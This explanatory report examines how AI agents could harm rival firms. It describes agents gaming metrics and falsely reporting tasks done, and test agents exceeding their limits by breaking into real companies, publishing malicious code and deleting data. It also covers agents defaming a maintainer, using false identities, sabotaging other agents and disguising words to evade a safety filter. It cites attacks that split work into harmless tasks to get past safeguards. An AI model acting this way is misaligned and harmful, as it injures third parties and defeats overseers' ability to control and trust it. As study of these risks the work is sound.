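*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight firms that start with the same stock and $500,000 in cash and compete for 500 days. A language-model agent runs each firm. Every seven days it can change the firm's prices, orders, marketing, research spending and other policies. Customers choose among the firms' products or buy nothing, so a firm can take sales from its rivals or attract new customers.

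To measure the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers run the market twice with the same seed, the number that determines the simulation's random events. In the first run, all eight models compete. In the second, fixed business rules control Sol's firm while the other seven models keep their places, though they can respond differently to the new competitor. Sol's gain is its result in the first run minus the fixed rules' result in the second. Its effect on its rivals is the difference in the other seven firms' combined result between the two runs.

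Yan and colleagues did this for each model with three seeds. The table shows the average differences in dollars.

| Model | Own gain | Combined effect on seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116,360 | +350,330 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +131,550 | −221,220 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23,280 | +133,640 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +13,620 | −97,820 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53,090 | +108,870 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54,960 | −518,290 |
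| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327,000 | −131,050 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460,220 | −179,670 |

Sol and Astra gained similar amounts, but their rivals fared differently. Sol's rivals lost more than Sol gained, while Astra's rivals did better than they would have against the fixed rules, mostly by losing less. The eight firms together lost money in all three markets that all eight models shared.

Greater harm to rivals did not go with greater success. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost its rivals the most and still did worse than the fixed rules, so an agent can do a lot of damage simply by running its own business badly. Yan and colleagues found that Doubao followed DeepSeek's prices and sometimes added further discounts, which means DeepSeek's unprofitable price cuts may have spread to Doubao.

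Sol's effect seems to come mainly from winning customers. It spent heavily on marketing and capacity, and it took more consumer orders than Astra in every seed. Sol's rivals lost more revenue than they saved by spending less. With Astra in the market, rivals cut their spending by more than their revenue fell. Yan and colleagues offer these patterns as hypotheses because they did not vary marketing or capacity separately.

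Three seeds are also very few. Sol did better than the fixed rules in all three, but the combined result of all eight firms was lower with Sol in two and higher in one. The effect of one model on another varied even more. The researchers ran every line-up two more times with one of the seeds, which gave five results for each of the 56 pairings. The average effect was larger than the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary from run to run, in only four of the 56. One of the four was Sol's effect on Claude Sonnet 5, which lost an average of $195,660 over the three main seeds.

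The combined results depend less on the choice of fixed rules. When the researchers used a policy that left the firm's starting settings unchanged, the market-wide effect kept the same direction for seven of the eight models, though they ran this check with only one seed.

CEO Arena doesn't test cut-offs or agreements between firms. Its agents can't message one another, and one firm's purchases never leave a supplier short of stock for another, so Sol could not have bought up its rivals' inputs or threatened to withhold them. Judged by where its gains came from, Sol's success looks like ordinary competition, although its rivals lost $221,220. A version with a shared, limited supply would let researchers measure how much more rivals would lose if an agent could also cut off their inputs.

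## How can reputation and personal pressure be used against a rival?

A hospital can't test every sensor before it orders, so it relies on reviews, other hospitals' experience and search results for B's name. Lenders and job applicants also judge B on incomplete information. B can therefore lose an order, a loan or a job applicant over a false claim before anyone checks whether the claim is true.

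### What a rival gains from damaged trust

Suppose A's agent spreads a false report that B's sensor reads low in cold rooms, and hospitals become willing to pay 15 less for it than for A's. Losing 15 on the price of each sensor has the same effect on B as paying 15 more to make it, so A's profit rises from 900 to 1,225, as in the worked example.

A may also suffer if hospitals that read about one faulty sensor become wary of the whole design. If hospitals will also pay 7.5 less for A's sensor, A earns 900 again. If they will pay 15 less for both sensors, each firm earns 625. A gains only if its own sensor loses less than half as much value as B's.

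A truthful report of a real fault would lose B the same orders, but it would also keep hospitals from buying a bad sensor. Selective claims fall somewhere between truthful reports and false ones. A's agent could send hospitals only the one bad review that B received among fifty good ones, which would be accurate but misleading.

A hospital can settle a claim about a product by testing it, although the test may take longer than the hospital can wait. Claims about a firm are harder to disprove, and they can become partly true because people believe them. If a chip supplier hears that B is running out of money, for example, it may demand payment in advance, which leaves B with less money.

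An attack on a named person can work even if nobody believes it, because the person may give in to make it stop. B's chief engineer, for example, might resign. If an anonymous blog accuses a hospital purchasing manager of favouring B, the manager might give A the next order to look impartial. Legal threats and blackmail put similar pressure on people in private, but a public attack also reaches their colleagues and future employers.

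### Fake reviews among human competitors

The best evidence that firms attack their competitors' reputations comes from hotels. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of nearly 3,000 American hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Only people who had booked a room through Expedia could post a review on it, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor, so a fake review there cost almost nothing.

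A bad hotel should get bad reviews on both TripAdvisor and Expedia, so the researchers measured how much worse each hotel's reviews were on TripAdvisor and checked whether the difference was larger for hotels with a competitor close by. They expected most fake reviews to come from independent hotels with small owners. Such an owner keeps the whole gain from a fake review, while a large company that owns many hotels risks a scandal that hurts all of them.

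The results fitted this prediction. A hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more negative TripAdvisor reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had around 120 reviews on the site. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners. Mayzlin and colleagues did not identify any individual fake reviews, but any innocent explanation has to account for why a neighbour's ownership affects a hotel's reviews more on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post, than on the site that checks bookings.

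In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied more than 300,000 Yelp reviews of Boston-area restaurants, about 16% of which Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Suspicious negative reviews were more common for restaurants that faced more competition, while suspicious praise was more common for those with few reviews or recent bad ones.

Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so a review it flags isn't necessarily fake. Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews, and found similar patterns. This supports their findings on self-promotion more than those on attacks, because businesses usually buy reviews to praise themselves.

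These studies predate language-model agents, which make fake reviews easier to write. On a site like Expedia, though, a saboteur would still have to pay for a room before posting one. An anonymous review would probably do B less harm than it would do a hotel, because hospital sensors have fewer buyers than hotel rooms and a purchasing manager can phone another hospital to ask about them.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

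Matplotlib is a widely used free software library for drawing charts. Volunteer maintainers, including Scott Shambaugh, decide which changes to its code to accept. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate agents on their own machines.

Willison (2026) reports that Shambaugh closed the request and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, the post appeared 30 to 40 minutes after the refusal. The agent later apologised.

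The accusation left out most of the reasons for the refusal. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that the maintainers had set this easy task aside for beginners. They later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would have rejected the code regardless of who wrote it.

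Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests that many readers judged the dispute on the first account they saw. The news site Ars Technica then unintentionally added to the false statements he had to correct by publishing an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and apologised.

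The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The operator apologised but had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

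Outsiders cannot verify the operator's account. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and had published the post eight hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. Judging by the log, probably nobody was typing every step, but the operator could still have sent a single instruction or told the agent beforehand to retaliate against critics.

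The agent's personality file, which both the operator and the agent could edit, contained the line "Don't stand down". The operator could not say which model had added or changed some of the lines. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator has deleted the agent's machine, which probably destroyed the best evidence. It is also unclear which model wrote the post, because the operator had switched between models from several developers.

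Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think, because someone who did could use a hundred agents to attack thousands of people. That is a fair point about the danger to victims, but the difference matters to A's managers, because a ban on ordering such attacks would not stop an agent that starts one by itself.

The case shows that an agent able to publish online can produce a personal attack within an hour of a refusal, and that some readers will believe it. The attack did not get the code accepted. Shambaugh was a gatekeeper rather than a competitor, so he was most like a hospital purchasing manager who has turned down A's sensor.

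### False identities in a British government test

The second case comes from *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet.

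Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, but the runs weren't fully independent, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that Mythos 5 agents coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. False identities created by one agent could therefore help later agents.

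SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the most serious sequence of events began in late July, when an agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project called myNetwork was connected to its target. The agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning.

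Reuters (2026) reports that the agent then used its first account to insist that the change was harmless. Next, it used a second account, in the name of an invented German engineer, to agree with the first and press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for help and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change.

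The Matplotlib agent had attacked the person who refused its code, while this agent invented a supporter. Demir seemed outnumbered two to one to anyone following the discussion, but he was arguing with a single agent. A's agent could similarly make it look as if several unconnected hospitals had the same complaint about B.

AISI had neither told the agent to deceive people nor told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not establish whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, since parts of its written reasoning suggested that it did and other parts suggested that it did not. AISI was investigating its own mistake, and said it intended to have the evaluation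 organisation METR review the incident independently.

The incident shows that a capable model can use false identities against real people without being told to deceive. It doesn't show how often this would happen with the filters on, or in ordinary business. No rival firm was involved, and Demir was just in the agent's way. He could check his suspicion by running the code, while a purchasing manager has no equally quick way to check a rumour that B is about to go bankrupt.

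### How persuasive AI systems are

An agent needs to be convincing as well as cheap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared how persuasive AI systems and several groups of people were in four experiments. The 6,923 participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

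In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
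|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been due to chance.

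The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. An AI would therefore gain little from this advantage in a short fake review, but could use it fully in a long exchange with a hospital's purchasing manager.

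False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. If hospital staff are no better at spotting errors, A's agent could include false statements about B in a long message without losing much credibility.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion changed what people did. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. These are small sums, and neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

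The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. So a single conversation would help A most if it took place shortly before a hospital ordered.

The study probably overstates what a pressure campaign could achieve. Participants had agreed to a paid conversation and heard only one side. A busy manager may ignore A's messages, and B's agent can reply at equal length. The human persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts, such as a sales representative who has served a hospital for ten years. The experiments did not involve accusations or threats, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent can frighten somebody into giving way.

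### Do cheap accusations lose their force?

If every firm can produce convincing accusations at almost no cost, hospitals may stop believing them. Suppose one sensor maker in ten has a real fault, and a real fault has an 80% chance of leading to an honest public complaint. If 5% of all makers, faulty or not, also attract a false complaint, a hospital that sees a complaint should put the chance of a real fault at about 64%. If agents raise the share of makers facing false complaints to 60%, a complaint should raise the hospital's estimate only from 10% to about 15%. Hospitals would then have much less reason to believe either A's false accusation or a nurse's honest warning about a dangerous sensor.

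This protection depends on hospitals knowing how common false complaints have become. A hospital that still assumes the old rate of 5% will keep believing most complaints, so the first firms to use agents this way could gain before buyers adjust. Buyers may adjust slowly. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could rarely tell when a claim was false, and in earlier work the study cites, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Hotel owners seem to have expected fake reviews to work even on a site where anyone could post.

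Even a sceptical hospital may react to a weak accusation against B. If A's and B's sensors are equally good and cost the same, a rise in the estimated risk of buying from B from 10% to 15% could be enough to send the whole order to A. The hospital gives up nothing by choosing A, while investigating the complaint takes time. Scepticism protects B better when its sensor is clearly superior, because the hospital would then get a worse sensor by switching.

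Hospitals could instead rely on sources that are harder to fake, such as verified purchasers or colleagues they know. That would help established firms, because a new company has few customers to vouch for it. It would also lead people to ignore some useful critics. Demir was a stranger to the myNetwork project, and a maintainer who had learned to ignore strangers' warnings might have accepted the malicious code.

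## What happens when agents sabotage each other's work?

Wiping a rival firm's calibration data or shutting down its ordering page makes the rival lose work directly, whereas a rumour does harm only if somebody believes it. The best evidence on such direct sabotage comes from experiments in which agents could access each other's programs.

### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment designed after it had seen similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different programming language. In one example the three languages were Rust, TypeScript and Go. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, no agent knew the others existed.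 Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers ran each model 120 times.

The agents had conflicting instructions, so their changes soon interfered with each other. Each agent was following its own instructions, but whichever model they used, the agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. A programmer whose work kept disappearing might instead ask whether a colleague was working on the same thing.

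The agents then protected their own versions and sabotaged the others'. Some wrote programs that repeatedly searched for competing processes and stopped them. Others disabled their competitors' user accounts or planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

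Some agents considered going ahead even though they recognised the harm. A Claude Mythos Preview agent wrote that removing the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable. If all three agents reason this way, each has a motive to lock the others out first.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict. Mythos 5 ended about 118 of its 120 runs (98%) in a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

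In many of the successful runs, an agent worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then left apologies in the project's files, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. This does little lasting harm on a test server, but if A's agent took down B's ordering page on the day a hospital was due to order, restoring the page that evening would not recover the lost order. Anthropic adds that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

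Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to achieve. This is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of this difference. The agents in each run were also copies of the same model, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 would fare against Opus 4.6. A firm can't choose which model its rival uses, and an agent willing to make peace may be locked out before it can propose anything.

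### Fighting without opposing instructions

Agents can sabotage each other's work even without conflicting instructions. Anthropic reports a case in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5. Researchers had given separate agents maths problems, but a fault sometimes placed several agents in the same working directory, where they shared files and a limited allowance of requests to outside software.

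Many of these agents stopped the others' processes and tried to protect their own with disguised names and decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down for using certain words, so they began to write in a disguised vocabulary. None of them would have gained from another's wrong answer. Anthropic found only this one case when monitoring its internal use, but it suggests that unexplained interruptions and a shared resource can be enough to make agents sabotage each other.

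Agents can also block one another without attacking. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They checked the queue about 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. If A's agent checked a chip supplier's stock that often, B might be unable to place an order and could easily mistake the traffic for sabotage.

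### The tournament

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by measuring how well the application performed in each language and agreeing to keep the winner. The Rust agent expected to win, and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

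An invented example shows why agents might agree to a contest biased against them. Suppose each user values the backend at 10 in the language they asked for, 4 in another language, and nothing if the fighting leaves it broken. A fair contest gives each agent a one-in-three chance of winning, so each user expects 6. If the Rust agent picks a measure that raises its chance to two in three, its user expects 8 and the other two expect 5 each. Even if the other agents were certain to lose, their users would get 4, which is better than the nothing they would get from endless fighting.

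Some user had to be disappointed, because the backend couldn't be in three languages. The problem is that the agents made the choice themselves. The user who wanted TypeScript might have had a good reason that a performance test ignores, such as a team of programmers who don't know Rust. An agent that stops and asks a person leaves the decision to somebody who may know this. Anthropic counts a truce whether the agents settle the matter themselves or ask a person, so a high truce rate doesn't show that the agents served their users well.

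A truce between rival firms' agents could do more harm than disappointing a user. If the agents of A and B ended a fight by dividing the hospitals between them, each hospital would have only one seller to buy from. A's managers might also object if their agent gave up an order that they would have won by cutting the price.

### Would rival firms' agents do the same?

Rival firms don't normally share a server, and neither would let the other's agent close its accounts. An agent would therefore have to break into the rival's systems before it could do what the agents in the experiment did with ordinary commands.

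Some systems are shared, however. A hospital might let both firms' agents maintain the server that collects readings from its sensors. If an update by A's agent stopped B's software, B's agent would face much the same puzzle as the agents in the experiment. It would also know that A benefits when B's sensors fail, so it would have more reason to suspect sabotage than the three agents working on one backend did.

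Most conflicts in business also leave more room for compromise. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies programmers who each assign a task to their own coding agent, when the agents don't know about one another. In one example, two requested features need the same place in a command, but a programmer can satisfy both requests by giving each feature its own setting. Likewise, a hospital group may buy some sensors from A and some from B. An order that only one firm can win is closer to Anthropic's experiment.

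Agents may avoid the problem if they can work separately. Anthropic also had groups of agents build a computer game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents rarely clashed because they mostly kept to their own files, which they couldn't do with a single backend.

The experiment may understate the danger in one respect, because nobody told its agents to beat the others. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated scientific peer review with more open rivalry. Fifty agents submitted papers and reviewed each other's for ten rounds, and in some versions a reviewer could sabotage a rival's paper. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, whose members could favour one another's papers. Under two versions of the rules, ring members using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% and 80% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% and 20% for agents outside the rings.

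A ring that wants as many of its papers accepted as possible has a reason to sabotage outsiders, but ring members still sabotaged more often than other agents, 39% of the time, when each agent's only goal was its own success. Ring membership had no effect on a simple numerical agent with the same goal. Belonging to a side therefore seems to have made the language model more hostile than its incentives justified, and a firm's agent always belongs to a side. However, the simulation openly offered sabotage as an option, which makes it easier to choose than a method the agent has to invent.

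Some models fail to help other agents even when they share a goal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had agents work on tasks that required information held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sending it, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Some of the eight models tested still withheld information or sent it late, although they gained nothing by doing so. An agent's refusal to cooperate is therefore weak evidence that its principal is hostile.

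### Sabotage through the rival's own agent

A might not need access to B's server if it could persuade B's agent to do the damage. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how easily outsiders can influence agents. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software used in the Matplotlib incident, with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. They had email, a chat server, memory that lasted between conversations, and broad control of their own virtual machines.

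In the first case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, the researcher told it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked the researcher to confirm, instead of its owner, then carried out the reset and lost access to its mail.

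Other agents in the study obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted this. If B's agent behaved like this, A could disable B's email by sending the agent a few polite messages, and the agent might then tell B's managers that all was well.

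Lasting memory could prolong such an attack. These agents could edit their own notes and operating instructions during a conversation, and the software reloaded the instruction files at every turn. If A's agent persuaded B's agent to save a false rule, such as "always confirm supplier changes with this address", the rule could affect B's purchases for weeks.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses, so their cases don't show how often such attacks succeed. Their set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk directly to an agent. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. In these conditions, the agents were more likely to cause harm when someone manipulated them than on their own initiative.

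### Break-ins by agents under test

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic has described four such incidents, involving seven test runs. In each run, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

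In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. It first looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

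Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from different points in that attack, it continued the attack in most runs. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

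Anthropic at first blamed operational mistakes, because the models had regularly described the internet as part of a simulation. But when researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. A different change worked better on Opus 4.7, which was much less likely to proceed when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so how a firm describes an agent's permissions can matter a great deal.

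In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The rate was lower, but still about 30%, for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real targets.

Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Gibson's *Google agents attack outside companies* (2026) reports that Google confirmed three breaches from May 2026 by a model it had told to attack a fictional company. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes how a Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed a company's internal systems after a testing firm accidentally gave it internet access.

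In the most extreme case, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran code on 41 of its production machines. The agents were supposed to work separately but had turned an internal software store into a message board. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the board once without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. Some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that other agents were doing it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the case is weak evidence of how agents with normal safeguards would behave. Even so, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected their systems, according to Tom's Guide.

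These incidents show that agents can carry out long attacks on real companies and that a written limit may not stop them, but they don't show commercial rivalry. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond their exercises. According to *PROVE* (2026), METR found that OpenAI's agents were trying to make the test's scoring program pass tasks that nobody could solve. The agents would have had the same reason to break in even if it hadn't harmed Hugging Face, so the attack wasn't obstruction.

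The victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell whether it was sabotage. Hugging Face distributes models that compete with OpenAI's, so it could reasonably have suspected an attack by a rival until investigators examined the agents' records. If one firm's agent entered a rival's systems to find a file it needed, the rival would see the same signs of intrusion as in sabotage and might retaliate.

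People can also direct such abilities at a chosen target. Anderson recalls that in 2025 a hacking group used Claude in a cyber espionage campaign. The group had the model break the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. This got past Anthropic's safeguards. A firm could try the same method to sabotage a competitor, and no single agent would need to understand the overall purpose.

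No public report appears to describe an AI agent sabotaging a commercial rival of the firm it works for, with or without instructions. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim may never identify the attacker, and a firm that finds such an act in its own agent's logs has little reason to announce it. The laboratories' incidents became public largely because the companies were examining their own tests. Even then, Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of its four incidents, which dated from January and was found only in August.

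## Why do conflicts between agents escalate?

A conflict escalates when each side answers the other's harmful act with one at least as harmful. For example, if firm B's agent suspects firm A of breaking into B's systems, it may retaliate, and A's agent may then retaliate in turn. Escalation usually leaves both firms poorer than if they had left each other alone, but it can happen even when both agents calculate correctly.

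### How the threat of retaliation keeps the peace

When obstruction costs 100 in the sensor market, each firm earns 900 per period if neither obstructs. If only one obstructs, it earns 1,125 and its rival earns 400. If both obstruct, they earn 525 each. In a single period, a firm therefore earns more by obstructing, whatever its rival does. But if the firms compete for many periods, each can punish the other later for obstructing, and that prospect may be enough to deter them.

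The harshest threat is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call "grim trigger". B leaves A alone until A obstructs it once, then obstructs A in every later period. If A starts the conflict, it gains 225 now and loses 375 in each later period. How much those losses matter depends on the weight *d* that A gives to the next period compared with this one. A low *d* may mean A is impatient or that the rivalry could soon end.

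The later losses are worth 375 × *d*/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint is at least as profitable for A if that value is 225 or more, so *d* must be at least (1,125 − 900) / (1,125 − 525) = 0.375. So if A cares equally about present and future profit, the threat works as long as the firms have at least a 37.5% chance of still being rivals in the next period.

The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to obstruct earns 525 by obstructing too and only 400 by not obstructing. But peace isn't guaranteed, because if each firm expects the other to obstruct forever, obstructing is still its best choice, however much it values future earnings.

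### Feuds that begin with a mistake

Permanent retaliation works badly when agents make mistakes. If B's agent blames A for an outage caused by a faulty cable, the peace ends permanently. If each agent made such a mistake in 1% of periods, the peace would last about 50 periods on average.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy, in which an agent starts peacefully and then copies its rival's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that two players using it can get stuck after an error. If B's agent wrongly thinks A obstructed it, B obstructs in the next period. In the period after that, A copies the obstruction while B copies A's peaceful move. The firms then take turns obstructing each other, and each earns 1,125 and 400 in alternate periods, or 762.5 on average.

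Another mistake is equally likely to restore peace or to lead both firms to obstruct at once. In the long run, the firms spend a quarter of their periods in each of four states: peace, obstruction by A alone, obstruction by B alone, and obstruction by both. Each firm averages (900 + 1,125 + 400 + 525) / 4 = 737.5 per period. More accurate agents would start fewer feuds by mistake but also end fewer, so this average would stay the same unless they stopped making mistakes altogether.

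Occasional forgiveness solves most of the problem. If each agent randomly forgives a quarter of offences, a feud ends after three reprisals on average. With mistakes in 1% of periods, each firm then averages about 889, compared with 737.5 without forgiveness.

Forgiveness lowers an agent's profit against a rival that never stops obstructing it. An agent that forgives a quarter of the time earns about 494 per period against such a rival, compared with 525 if it always retaliated. The rival's profit rises from 525 to 675, but it could earn 900 if it never obstructed. If the agent forgave more than 55% of offences, however, even a patient rival would gain by obstructing it from time to time.

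Forgiveness also needs to be unpredictable. An agent using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two offences in a row, so a rival that knew the rule could obstruct in every other period and never face a reprisal. The rival would average 1,012.5 and its victim 650. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) nevertheless describes the strategy as forgiving under noise and resistant to exploitation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents random forgiveness as a way to be generous while being harder to exploit.

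Limited retaliation also does better in simulations. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studied games in which players can revise their moves until a deadline, with error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. Limited retaliation coped with errors better than permanent retaliation, but it lost this advantage as the retaliation became more severe.

Competition between strategies doesn't always favour forgiveness. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) had very simple strategies compete in a game where players take turns and sometimes make errors. Some populations settled on a cooperative mixture in which the most common strategy retaliates once and then tries to restore cooperation. Others ended up with permanent retaliation or constant defection. Developers who keep whichever agents perform best against existing rivals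 could also get either result, depending on the rivals.

A conflict can escalate even if both agents intend only to match the harm they have suffered. If each overestimates that harm by 20%, the tenth reprisal will be about six times as large as the original act.

### Spending races

Wanting the same prize can also lead two firms to spend more and more, even if neither is retaliating. In a Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If A spends $200,000 on lawyers and B spends $100,000, A has a two-in-three chance.

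When both firms spend *x*, one more dollar raises A's chance of winning by 1/(4*x*). For a prize worth *V*, that dollar is worth *V*/(4*x*) to A, so A keeps spending until *x* reaches *V*/4. If the prize is $1 million, each firm spends $250,000. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had spent the same tiny amount, but together they have spent half the value of the prize.

The waste is greater when the firm that spends the most is certain to win. In this contest, which economists call an all-pay auction, both firms pay what they spend, win or lose. If one firm's spending were predictable, its rival could win by spending slightly more. Two equal rivals therefore each choose an amount at random from zero to *V*, with every amount equally likely. Each spends *V*/2 on average, so together they expect to spend the full value of the prize, and neither expects a profit. Half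 the time, they spend more in total than the prize is worth.

The firms in an all-pay auction choose their spending once. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, bidders can see each other's bids and keep raising them. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay.

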